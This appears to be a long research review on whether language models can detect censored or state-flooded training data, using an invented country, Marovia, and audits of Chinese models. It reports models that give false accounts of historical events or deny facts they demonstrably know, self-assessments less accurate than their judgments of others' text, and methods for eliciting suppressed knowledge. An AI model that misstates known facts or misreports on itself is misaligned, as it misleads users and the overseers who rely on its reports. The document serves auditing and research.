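
Models can report some facts about themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) describes models that learned to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, so it was not just repeating something it had memorized about itself. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code described their own code as insecure.

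A model can predict how it would answer a question by using the same weights that would produce the answer. Documents deleted from its training data leave it no behaviour of this kind to predict. A model trained on Marovian newspapers might correctly predict that it would describe the Lantern March as a small disturbance, but this self-knowledge would not help it work out that the newspapers had left something out.

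### Why a banned name looks like an obscure one

A model with all these abilities could report that the name Ilse Varn is unfamiliar, estimate that it appeared fewer than a hundred times in its training data, and predict that it would decline to guess her profession. But it could give the same answers about a village pharmacist whom nobody had ever written about, so they wouldn't reveal that Marovia's censors had deleted Varn's encyclopedia entry.

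The way models learn explains much of the difficulty. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) points out that a model trained on selected data learns what is true of the data that got through the selection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a censor removed 40 of 100 reports on Marovian marches for describing police violence, and that 6 such reports survived. If *S* = 1 means that a report survived, then

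$$P(\text{violence} \mid \text{march}, S=1) = \frac{6}{60} = 0.10, \qquad P(\text{violence} \mid \text{march}) = \frac{46}{100} = 0.46$$

A model trained on the surviving reports learns the first figure. To correct it, the model would need information about how reports with *S* = 0 differ from the rest, but every report in its training data has *S* = 1. A model can learn to tell poems from recipes because its corpus contains both, but it has no deleted reports to compare with the surviving ones.

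Censorship is only one cause of gaps in training data. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of programming forums, where people usually reply to a question only if they know the answer. The posts teach a model how experts answer but contain little evidence of how many readers were stumped. Post-training can partly make up for this. Gemma 2's developers, for instance, included examples that encourage the model to decline to answer when it lacks the facts. But a model can learn from such examples to decline whenever a subject is unfamiliar, without learning to work out why it is unfamiliar.

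Ordinary pretraining also doesn't label each document with its publisher or the government that controlled the publisher. The lack of labels is less of an obstacle to detecting flooding, because many web pages name their source and official prose has a recognizable style.

The most promising way for a model to detect censorship is to compare how much it can recall about a subject with how much it should be able to recall. The forty links to Ilse Varn's missing entry are one clue to such a gap, but there is no similar clue for the pharmacist. Combining these clues takes out-of-context reasoning, which models can sometimes do. An experiment could show whether they do it well enough to recognize censorship.

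### An experiment with three models

The experiment needs to compare events whose coverage the researchers have removed with events that are merely rare but otherwise alike.

1. Choose 300 events that nobody has tried to hide, such as floods, strikes and local scandals, each with several hundred documents in the corpus.
2. Divide the events at random into three groups of 100, and prepare three versions of the corpus. Each version leaves one group's coverage intact, censors the second group and thins the third. The groups swap roles between versions, so every event is intact once, censored once and thinned once.
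3. To censor an event, delete all the documents that are mainly about it and leave the passing references. To thin an event, delete documents about it at random, until a trial model can recall about as little as it can about a censored one.
4. Train one model on each version, and give all three the same post-training, with no mention of these events.
5. Ask each model, for each event, how likely it is that somebody deliberately removed coverage of it from the training text.

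Step 3 matters most because, if the censored events were less familiar than the thinned ones, a model could pass by giving a higher probability of censorship to whichever events it recalled worst. Small trial models could show how much thinning is needed to match the two groups, and the final analysis could compare only events that the models recall equally badly.

The choice of events also means that a model can do well only by using the traces the deletions left behind. It can't pass by repeating press reports of censorship, because nobody has reported removals that the researchers invented. General writing about censorship can therefore stay in the corpus, so that the models know what the question means. Knowing that governments censor protests more often than floods won't help a model either, because the researchers assign events at random.

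A suitable measure is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of removal to a randomly chosen censored event than to a randomly chosen thinned one. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. Suppose a model gives three censored events probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three thinned events 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The censored event has the higher probability in seven of the nine possible pairs of one censored and one thinned event, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Ties count as half, so a model that answers 0.9 for every event scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

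With 100 events of each kind, a model guessing at random would score between about 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of runs. A second comparison, between censored events and events with intact coverage, would help identify what a model had noticed.

| What the model does | AUC, censored against intact | AUC, censored against thinned |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a general warning | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Notices thin knowledge | Well above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
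| Recognizes deliberate removal | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 |

Only the result in the last row would count as recognition, and it should hold in all three models. Since every event is censored in one model and thinned in another, the researchers could also run the counterfactual test 300 times, checking whether suspicion of the same event is higher when its coverage has been censored.

A score near 0.5 in the right-hand column could mean that the models missed the traces or that there were none to find. To tell which, the researchers could have people, or a separate program, sort the censored events from the thinned ones using the surviving documents about each event. If they can do it, the training text contained evidence that the models failed to use; otherwise, the test was impossible.

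The researchers should also ask the question in two ways. In one, the model answers immediately. In the other, it first writes down what it can recall about the event, the place and the surrounding months. The second method will probably work better, given how much a list of facts helped the judges of medical notes. A correct answer reached this way would still count as recognition, even though the model would be reasoning from its own notes.

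The first attempt would probably use small models because training is expensive. Success would show that recognition is possible, but failure would be little evidence about larger models, which tend to be better at connecting facts from different documents. A cheaper version would further train an existing model on documents about an invented country such as Marovia. But invented documents may be tidier than real ones, and training on them last would probably exaggerate their effect, as in the Llama experiment.

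Researchers have built parts of this experiment. *Deep Ignorance* and Liu's work on Chinese court records both compared models trained with and without particular texts, but they measured the models' knowledge or surprisal, not whether the models could tell that someone had removed anything. Either project could become a small version of the test by adding a comparison model trained on a corpus with texts removed at random. Liu's models would also need post-training so that they could answer questions.

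## Models that know a fact but are trained not to say it

In the three-model experiment, the researchers would know which documents they had removed. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot doesn't know which documents, if any, were removed, so when the chatbot fails to describe a massacre, the cause could be its corpus or its post-training. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, published in October 2026, reported that Alibaba's Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and "has no memory of Tiananmen Square". Tests of several Qwen models suggest that they retain a good deal of information about such subjects, and that post-training trained them to deny or avoid it.

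### What one true answer shows

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose nine of a model's ten answers describe the Lantern March as a small disturbance, but the tenth describes how Ilse Varn led the crowd past the town hall and the police charged on the bridge. If those details are correct and weren't in the question, they are very unlikely to be guesses. The model must have learned them in training, and something keeps them out of the other nine answers.

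The details a model gives need to be specific, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing. It also helps if the details recur when the model is asked again, since a model that is making them up will usually give different ones each time.

Repeated wrong answers are only weak evidence that a model never learned a fact. If a model gives the true account 5% of the time, an auditor who asks ten times has only a 40% chance of seeing it. Asking a hundred times raises the chance to over 99%, but post-training might suppress the true account entirely, in which case asking more times wouldn't help. Researchers can often recover withheld knowledge by other methods. If those methods work on most censored subjects but fail on one, an auditor can infer that the model probably never learned about that one.

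### Ninety questions for Qwen3

Casademunt and colleagues used this reasoning to study what Chinese models withhold. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Great Leap Forward and the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions it answered least accurately, used ten to tune their methods, and tested on the other 90.

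A refusal counted as half right in this selection, so the test favours questions that Qwen3 answered with false statements over questions it always refused. The results therefore don't show how often Qwen3 misstates Chinese history in general.

The researchers built a list of correct facts by asking GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times and splitting its answers into separate claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and a second model judged it correct, which gave them more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about symbols that people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the list includes candles and the Goddess of Democracy, a statue that protesters built in the square.

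| Model | Reference facts in an average answer | Answers that contradict a reference fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |

Both Qwen models contradicted the facts more often than they refused to answer, so an audit that counted only refusals would have missed most of the problem. Over ten attempts at each question, the larger model still stated 68.8% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them, compared with 26.5% for the smaller model.

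The smaller model had learned more of the facts than those answers showed. When Casademunt and colleagues applied methods for recovering withheld knowledge, its figure rose to 73.2%, and the larger model's rose to 85.9%. The methods supplied no information about the 12 subjects, so the facts had to come from the models. Three much larger models gave similar results. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 26.1% to 92.0%.

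No method eliminated false answers. The models may never have learned some of the facts they still didn't state, and post-training may still be suppressing others. They could also have learned some official falsehoods as facts in pretraining, since state-coordinated text can change what a model says about China.

The researchers had asked GPT-5.2 for the best-known aspects of each subject, and people outside China have written about those at length. A censor who controls only the Chinese press can't remove that writing from a corpus that includes the English-language web. But if only local people wrote about a subject, such as a strike in a county town, the corpus could be censored so thoroughly that no method would recover anything about it.

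### Can a model spot its own false answers?

Casademunt and colleagues then tested whether the models could tell which of their own answers were false. In one version, they showed a model its answer as if another model had written it. In the other, they asked the model, right after it answered, whether its answer contained anything inaccurate or biased.

Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers it flagged and the share of true answers it let pass. Guessing scores 50%.

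| Judge | Answers from Qwen3-32B | Answers from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked about its own answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |

When an answer appeared to be someone else's, the larger Qwen model judged it almost as well as an uncensored model did. The smaller one flagged 95.5% of the false answers but also 29.0% of the true ones. These figures leave out partly right answers, which would have been harder to judge.

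Asking a model about its own answer worked less well. The smaller model did worse than guessing, because it flagged errors in 51.6% of its true answers and only 20.5% of its false ones. A model's statements about itself can therefore be much less reliable than its judgments of the same text. The same problem could arise when asking a model whether its training data was censored, since post-training can shape that answer too.

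The simplest explanation for the good scores is that the models compared each answer with facts they had learned. The models' internal activity provides some support for this. The researchers trained a probe on activity recorded when the models were told to be accurate or inaccurate about unrelated subjects. The probe then separated true from false answers about China with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% for the larger model and 82.7% for the smaller one.

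But a model might also flag false answers by their style. One of Qwen3's answers about Xinjiang begins with the claim that the government has always been committed to protecting Uyghur traditions. A reader who knew nothing about Xinjiang might distrust that sentence because it sounds like a press release. Researchers could test this by writing true statements in official prose and false ones in the style of an encyclopedia. If the model still told them apart, it would have to be using its knowledge of the facts.

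It could also be repeating what people have written about Chinese chatbots. Journalists have often reported that these chatbots give false answers about Tiananmen, and some of those reports may be in the training data. A model that had learned from them could flag any reassuring answer on the subject without checking it. That would be the first level of recognition again, except that the learned warning would be about Chinese models instead of Chinese sources.

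Even if the model does check the facts, it has not detected a gap in its corpus, because it can reject a false account of the Lantern March only if an accurate one remained in its training text. So when a model is good at spotting its own false answers on a subject, this suggests that its corpus was not thoroughly censored there.

Models sometimes describe the rules they follow. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), researchers at the China Media Project goaded Qwen3 into explaining how it answers questions about China's reputation. It replied that its answer should be "positive and constructive" and avoid negative statements. For other countries, it said it would be "neutral and objective".

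The model's description of its rules could be an accurate report of what post-training taught it, or a plausible guess based on public writing about Chinese AI rules. To find out, researchers could train copies of the model to follow different rules and check whether each copy's description matched its own rules. Even if the description were accurate, a user would learn about the model's instructions, not what its corpus lacked.

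### Where an answer gets lost

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives auditors another way to look for withheld knowledge. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 by asking it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles censored in China. As a control, it used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Maui wildfires.

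The model gave neither reasoning nor an answer for twelve of the sensitive topics. For another 72, its reasoning contained keywords from the question but its final answer contained none of them. Neither problem occurred with the control topics. Questions about courts, politics and history were the most affected, while questions about technology or the environment showed no detectable censorship.

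The keyword count is a rough measure because an answer can discuss a subject in different words, and a model can repeat keywords from a question without knowing anything about them. The content of the reasoning is better evidence. Qiu and colleagues found that R1's answers tended to drop references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization that its reasoning had supported.

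Four of the 12 empty replies came with the error message "Content Exists Risk", probably from a filter around the model rather than the model itself. Such filters are a third place where an answer can disappear, after the corpus and post-training. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), who studied how Chinese AI services comply with censorship law, argue that alignment techniques are too unreliable to meet the law's strict standards. A company therefore has reason to check questions and answers with a separate filter. An auditor can rule out such a filter by running a downloaded copy of the model.

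*R1dacted* reports that much of R1's censorship persists in the downloaded copy. The paper's dataset contains about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three American models did not flag as harmful. R1 skipped its usual reasoning in every case. It gave a stock reply favourable to China to 97.3% of the prompts and openly refused the rest.

The two studies selected their questions differently, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether R1 reasons before it censors an answer. Qiu and colleagues started from censored news topics and recorded how R1 responded. *R1dacted* kept only the prompts that triggered censorship, which it defined partly by the absence of reasoning. Its 10,030 prompts therefore show that R1 censors many answers without reasoning first, but they don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter this.

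When R1 skips its reasoning, an auditor has nothing to compare with the answer. The stock reply suggests that R1 learned this behavior in post-training, because a model that merely lacked information would be unlikely to skip its reasoning and recite a slogan. But the reply doesn't show whether R1 could have answered the question.

### Comparing languages

If a model's silence came mainly from censored Chinese training data, the silence should be worse in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, used this idea to separate the influence of training data from deliberate restriction. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States, most of them released in 2023, and asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

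| Model | Developed in | Refusals in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

Models generally refused more often in Chinese, as the corpus explanation predicts, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two groups' refusal rates were much closer on 30 less sensitive topics, which makes it harder to attribute the gap to weaker technology or a general reluctance to discuss politics. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap, but caution that their study doesn't prove regulation caused it.

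The comparison is limited because a gap in a corpus doesn't naturally produce a refusal. A model that has read nothing about a dissident is more likely to say that it doesn't know him or to make something up. False answers are therefore more relevant to missing knowledge than refusals are, and the groups' rates of false answers overlapped. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong 8.3% of the time, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%, while DeepSeek was completely wrong about 22% of the time.

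One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The model seems to have known little about him and made this up, though it might instead have learned in post-training to evade the question deliberately. The 100 repeated conversations could help show which explanation is right. If the model identified him correctly in even a few of them, it knew who he was, whereas a different profession each time would suggest that it didn't.

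Later tests also suggest more than one cause. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models out of ten on questions about Taiwan. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek Chat and Kimi K2.5, each scored 1 in both Chinese and English, which fits a restriction that applies regardless of language. Several Western models scored lower in Chinese than in English, which fits an influence from Chinese training text. Small differences mean little on a ten-point scale.

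Sometimes a model's English answer is more restricted than its Chinese one. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* reported that when the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative opinion abroad threatens China's national security, the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages public opinion, while the English answer followed the leadership's priorities more closely. This is only one question, but a censored Chinese corpus alone would not predict that result. Developers may have applied more post-training in English.

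### The audits of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech account of the test, reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise the models repeated the party line, changed the subject or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer about two thirds of the questions.

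The Chinese models usually gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China. But when asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. Unlike a refusal, this answer didn't show the user that something was being withheld.

Another company, Interpretic AI, asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. A language model used as a judge rated the answers to 98 of the 113 sensitive questions (86.7%) as censored. For a version that Interpretic had modified to remove the censorship, it rated 4 of the 113 as censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that the company did not say which model judged the answers or whether people checked its judgments. Interpretic itself warns that a full answer is not necessarily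 correct, so the drop to 4 shows that the modified model answers more fully, but not that it knows the facts.

*Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) reports that the security company Hirundo found a similar rate, with censorship, bias or propaganda in almost nine in ten of one Qwen model's answers on sensitive subjects. On Hirundo's own 500-question test, the figure for Qwen3-Coder, a model for programmers, was 46.6%. The results depend heavily on which model and questions an auditor chooses.

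All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. Aleph Alpha sells European governments an alternative to foreign AI, while Interpretic and Hirundo publish altered versions of Qwen. By 1 November 2026, the news site anoni.net had found no independent replication of Interpretic's and Hirundo's measurements and no reply from the Qwen team.

Chinese models also differ from each other. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese and American models hundreds of sensitive questions in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answers "Yes" and adds that the United Nations and others have documented the violations extensively. The model plainly learned this, and its developer either did not train it to hide the fact or tried and failed.

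### What the audits find outside China

Models from other countries also refuse many prompts that seem to test for Chinese censorship. Before building its own collection, *R1dacted* examined an existing set of 1,156 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts mentioned China but asked for something harmful, such as help with hacking. An auditor who gave those prompts only to DeepSeek would have mistaken ordinary safety training for political censorship.

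*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* compared harmful political requests, such as for help rigging an election, with similarly harmful nonpolitical ones. The extra tendency to refuse the political requests was 18.4 percentage points greater in four Chinese models than in four American ones. With so few models, that could easily be chance (p = 0.243). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, so the other two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, must have shown much the same pattern as the Chinese models.

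The same study also found that the Chinese models, when asked to classify requests, could tell plain criticism of a government from an attempt to organize people. They still refused some of the plain criticism.

On Aleph Alpha's questions, France's Mistral Small gave balanced answers 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 70% of the time. An answer can fail this test by being evasive or by repeating propaganda, so Claude's lower score doesn't show that it had learned the party line. On the Taiwan questions, GPT-4o mini scored 10 out of 10 in both languages, but the newer GPT-5.2 scored 7.

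Most surprisingly, Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, gave the party line in 17% of its answers. Aleph Alpha attributes this to training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI puts their number at about 3,500 out of 9.3 million and notes that the explanation is unproven. One example in roughly 2,700 seems too few to have this effect, unless those examples were concentrated on Chinese politics. Researchers could test the explanation by retraining the model without them.

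## Methods for flagging beliefs from doubtful sources

Aleph Alpha could not prove where Nemotron Cascade 2 learned the party line, because a trained model keeps no record of which examples produced which beliefs. Knowing the provenance of a text or belief, meaning where it came from, would let a user discount an answer that rests only on a government's claims. Some methods build provenance in during training, and others try to reconstruct it afterwards.

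### Labelling text by source

The most direct approach is to label every document and train the model to repeat the label. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using a small model and 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and its identifier combined the first letters of their surnames. They continued the model's pretraining on all the documents, then used half of them to train it to answer a question and cite the right identifier. They tested it on the other half, which had been included in the pretraining but not in the citation training.

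When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. For 47.3% of those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was also right. With random eight-digit identifiers, which give no hint of a document's content, that share was 39.8%.

An identifier that appeared only once per document worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. It worked better when the model recited the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Repeating the identifier after every sentence made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Training also required several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

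Each fact in this experiment appeared in only one document, but a real corpus may repeat a fact across thousands of documents. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. That would leave out the documents that most need labels for detecting censorship, although a belief might then stand out if the model could cite no reliable source for it.

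Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, use a label that is easier to produce, the document's website address. They put it in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it off so that the model would also work without it. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well across ten tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Adding an address to the prompt also changed the model's answers. It got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

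This model can't name its sources because the researchers never trained it to predict their addresses. But an auditor could ask it about the Lantern March twice, once under a Marovian newspaper's address and once under a foreign newspaper's. If the answers differed, the belief would depend on whose writing the model was imitating.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, ran a similar test with geography. They trained models on news articles labelled with web address, country and continent, then asked them 1,700 questions whose right answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. The larger model shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of the pairs. A model trained without labels but told the country in the prompt did so in 21.4%.

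The gain is modest. In another experiment, the researchers left one continent's news out of training, and the models got worse at predicting news from there, with or without labels. Labels that identify articles as coming from Marovia therefore can't make up for the articles that Marovia's censors deleted.

*KoCo* (2026) describes labels that go beyond a text's address and place it within a wider map of knowledge. Adding a reliable source's label to prompts improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden context from short prompts, though they caught up when prompts were longer. A model trained with labels might therefore be worse at recognizing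 official prose when a user pastes in a single unlabelled paragraph.

### Learning which sources to trust

A label identifies a source but doesn't show whether to believe it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn on its own which sources to believe, from how well their statements fit the rest of its training data.

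In one experiment, researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases such as "xyz" and trained a model on definitions of the aliases, mixed with questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random tags. The first tag marked definitions that always matched the answers, so if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers described a queen, while the second marked definitions that never matched.

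The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, but without any questions to check them against. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned to absorb more from a source that had been right before. *Out-of-Context Abduction* explains this as an inference from scattered training data to the hypothesis that the source is reliable.

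The effect was small, though stronger in larger models, and the data were artificial. In one test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why.

When the reliable tag was right for only 95% of the aliases, the model absorbed that tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's correct ones. The tag's overall reliability influenced the model more than the evidence in the training questions did. This is worrying for recognizing censorship, because a state newspaper that is accurate about football, floods and train times could earn a model's trust in the same way. The model might then believe what the newspaper printed about the march.

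Flooding would make this worse, because a source looks reliable to the model if it agrees with the other training text. If most text about Marovia is official, the official newspaper will look more reliable than the foreign report. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in the same way.

Even a model that discounts a source may be unable to flag the beliefs it learned from that source. In the main version of the experiment, a probe of the model's internal activity could not be used to identify which tag had come with an alias. The tag affected what the model learned, but the probe gave no evidence that information about the tag was still available when the model answered.

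Later studies name the source in the prompt, which should make the task easier. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a different figure. A sensible reader would move further towards the figure if the site was reliable. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, how far the models moved their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity.

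Newer and larger models were no better at this, though the newest in the study was GPT-5, well behind the best models of late 2026. Asking the models to rate the site before answering raised the correlation between how far their answers moved and the site's reliability to about 0.09. The models fell short both in rating sites, where their ratings correlated 0.41 with published ones, and in applying those ratings, which correlated 0.46 with how far their answers moved.

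Telling a model that a source is worthless may not stop the model from being swayed by it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the choice of a "predictor" that was supposedly right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. Both models shifted towards the predictor's choice, even when its stated accuracy was 0%, which should have pushed them away from it.

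### Tracing an answer to its training documents

If the developer has published the training corpus, a user can search it for the source of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. For the largest model it covers, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds. The search is this fast because the researchers sorted every position in the corpus in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. The system keeps the longest and least common passages, then shows up to ten documents containing each.

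If a model described the night of the Lantern March as "calm and orderly", OLMoTrace could show a user that the phrase came from twelve government newspapers. That would be very useful against flooding, but the tool depends on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after names in the code were changed, OLMoTrace fell far behind a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens. OLMoTrace could miss a paraphrase of an official article in the same way.

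Shared wording may also reveal little about a conclusion. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it.

Influence methods do look for causes. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer retrained the model without a given document. Actually retraining it once per document is impossible, so researchers use an approximation:

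$$I(z, q) \approx \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here *L* is the model's loss on a text, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, *z* is a training document, and *q* is the answer. Each gradient ∇*L* lists how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. The matrix *H* describes how the loss curves as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for that curvature.

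*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) applied a version of this to a model with 8 billion parameters and its full corpus of 160 billion tokens. Its method was the best at finding passages that affected the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. Many influential passages never mentioned the fact and instead strengthened the model's general expectations, such as which names are common or what kind of answer a question calls for. Similarly, a model might have learned to call the Lantern March a riot from a thousand articles about other marches.

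In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested such methods by removing the text that contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern and training a second model on the rest. When only the first model had learned the fact or pattern, they checked whether its influence scores pointed to the removed text. The highest-scoring passages were usually relevant, but often didn't contain the fact or pattern itself. They also cite an earlier study in which documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

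In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a model's answer back to its training documents. They train the model slightly towards the answer, then slightly away from it, and measure which documents the model then predicts better or worse. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they still call the underlying question "a fundamental open problem".

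None of these methods can find a document that isn't in the corpus. If the corpus is open, though, an auditor can run a simpler check by counting the documents that mention Oresk in each month of 1994 and seeing whether April has unusually few. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the companies keep their corpora private.

### Comparing languages, models and corpora

Anyone can compare a chatbot's answers in different languages, even without access to its training data. Asking about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English often produces different answers, which shows that at least one is wrong or incomplete, but not which one.

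Agreement between a model's answers in different languages, or between different models, is weaker evidence than it seems because the answers may share a source. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese-language state media, its English answers changed too. Two models may agree because both companies collected the same web pages, or because the models trust the same kinds of source. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) found that models from several companies trusted different kinds of source in roughly the same order.

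Suppose three models each label a claim as true, and each model labels 80% of true claims and 20% of false claims this way. If the models are independent, their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. If all three learned the claim from the same article, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 4.

Usually nobody knows whether the models share a source. If there is a 50% chance that they do, all three agree on a true claim with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656, and on a false one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104. The ratio is about 6 to 1, so that chance alone removes most of the value of asking three models.

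Answers can also become more consistent while becoming less accurate. In Li and colleagues' tests on disputed territories, pooling every claimant's state media made answers more consistent across languages but gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Wikipedia is a debatable answer key, but the result is still a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of truth.

A better comparison uses models trained on corpora controlled by different people. Even then, only some of the agreement is useful evidence. A model trained on Ruwiki and one trained on Russian Wikipedia would agree about most subjects because Ruwiki copied nearly all its pages from Russian Wikipedia. Their differences would be more informative, since they would tend to involve pages that Ruwiki's editors had changed.

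### Looking outside the suspect system

A model that can search the web can look for sources the censor doesn't control. Searching is the only method in this section that can supply a missing fact.

The search has to reach the right sources, and searching in a foreign language does not guarantee that, because governments publish a great deal in English for readers abroad. A user who switched from Russian to English to escape Russian state media could easily find more of it. Li and colleagues compared English-language articles from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets and found 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. On most of the ten topics they identified about Crimea, the Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the facts. One Russian outlet wrote that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia annexed it.

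The model must also make sensible use of what it finds. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, that contained an answer. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available. Every model repeated the document's answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so almost always, even though the same models could say which sources were better when asked directly. Models that reasoned before answering did best. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

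Retrieval may help least where it is most needed. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made better use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between a model's initial accuracy and the quality of the changes it made in response to those claims was 0.58. If the same holds for censored subjects, a model will handle a foreign report about a French strike better than one about a censored march in Oresk.

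### One belief, step by step

These methods are more useful when combined and applied to one belief at a time. Suppose a user asks whether anyone was hurt when police broke up the Lantern March. The model replies that nobody was, citing twelve Marovian newspapers that reported no injuries.

1. Ask who could have suppressed the contrary report, and why. Marovia's government controls the newspapers and would find injuries embarrassing, so start with a 50% chance that it dictated the coverage. If nobody had both the power and a motive, keep the belief and stop.
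2. Ask how much coverage to expect. The same newspapers print the attendance at every football match and quote witnesses to every fire, but none says how many people marched or quotes a marcher. Suppose a free press would leave out such details 20% of the time and a dictated one 80% of the time. The chance that the government dictated the coverage rises to 80%.
3. Look for independent sources, and count origins instead of reports. Three foreign websites say that marchers were injured, but two of them copied the third, a news agency that had interviewed a nurse. That makes one source.
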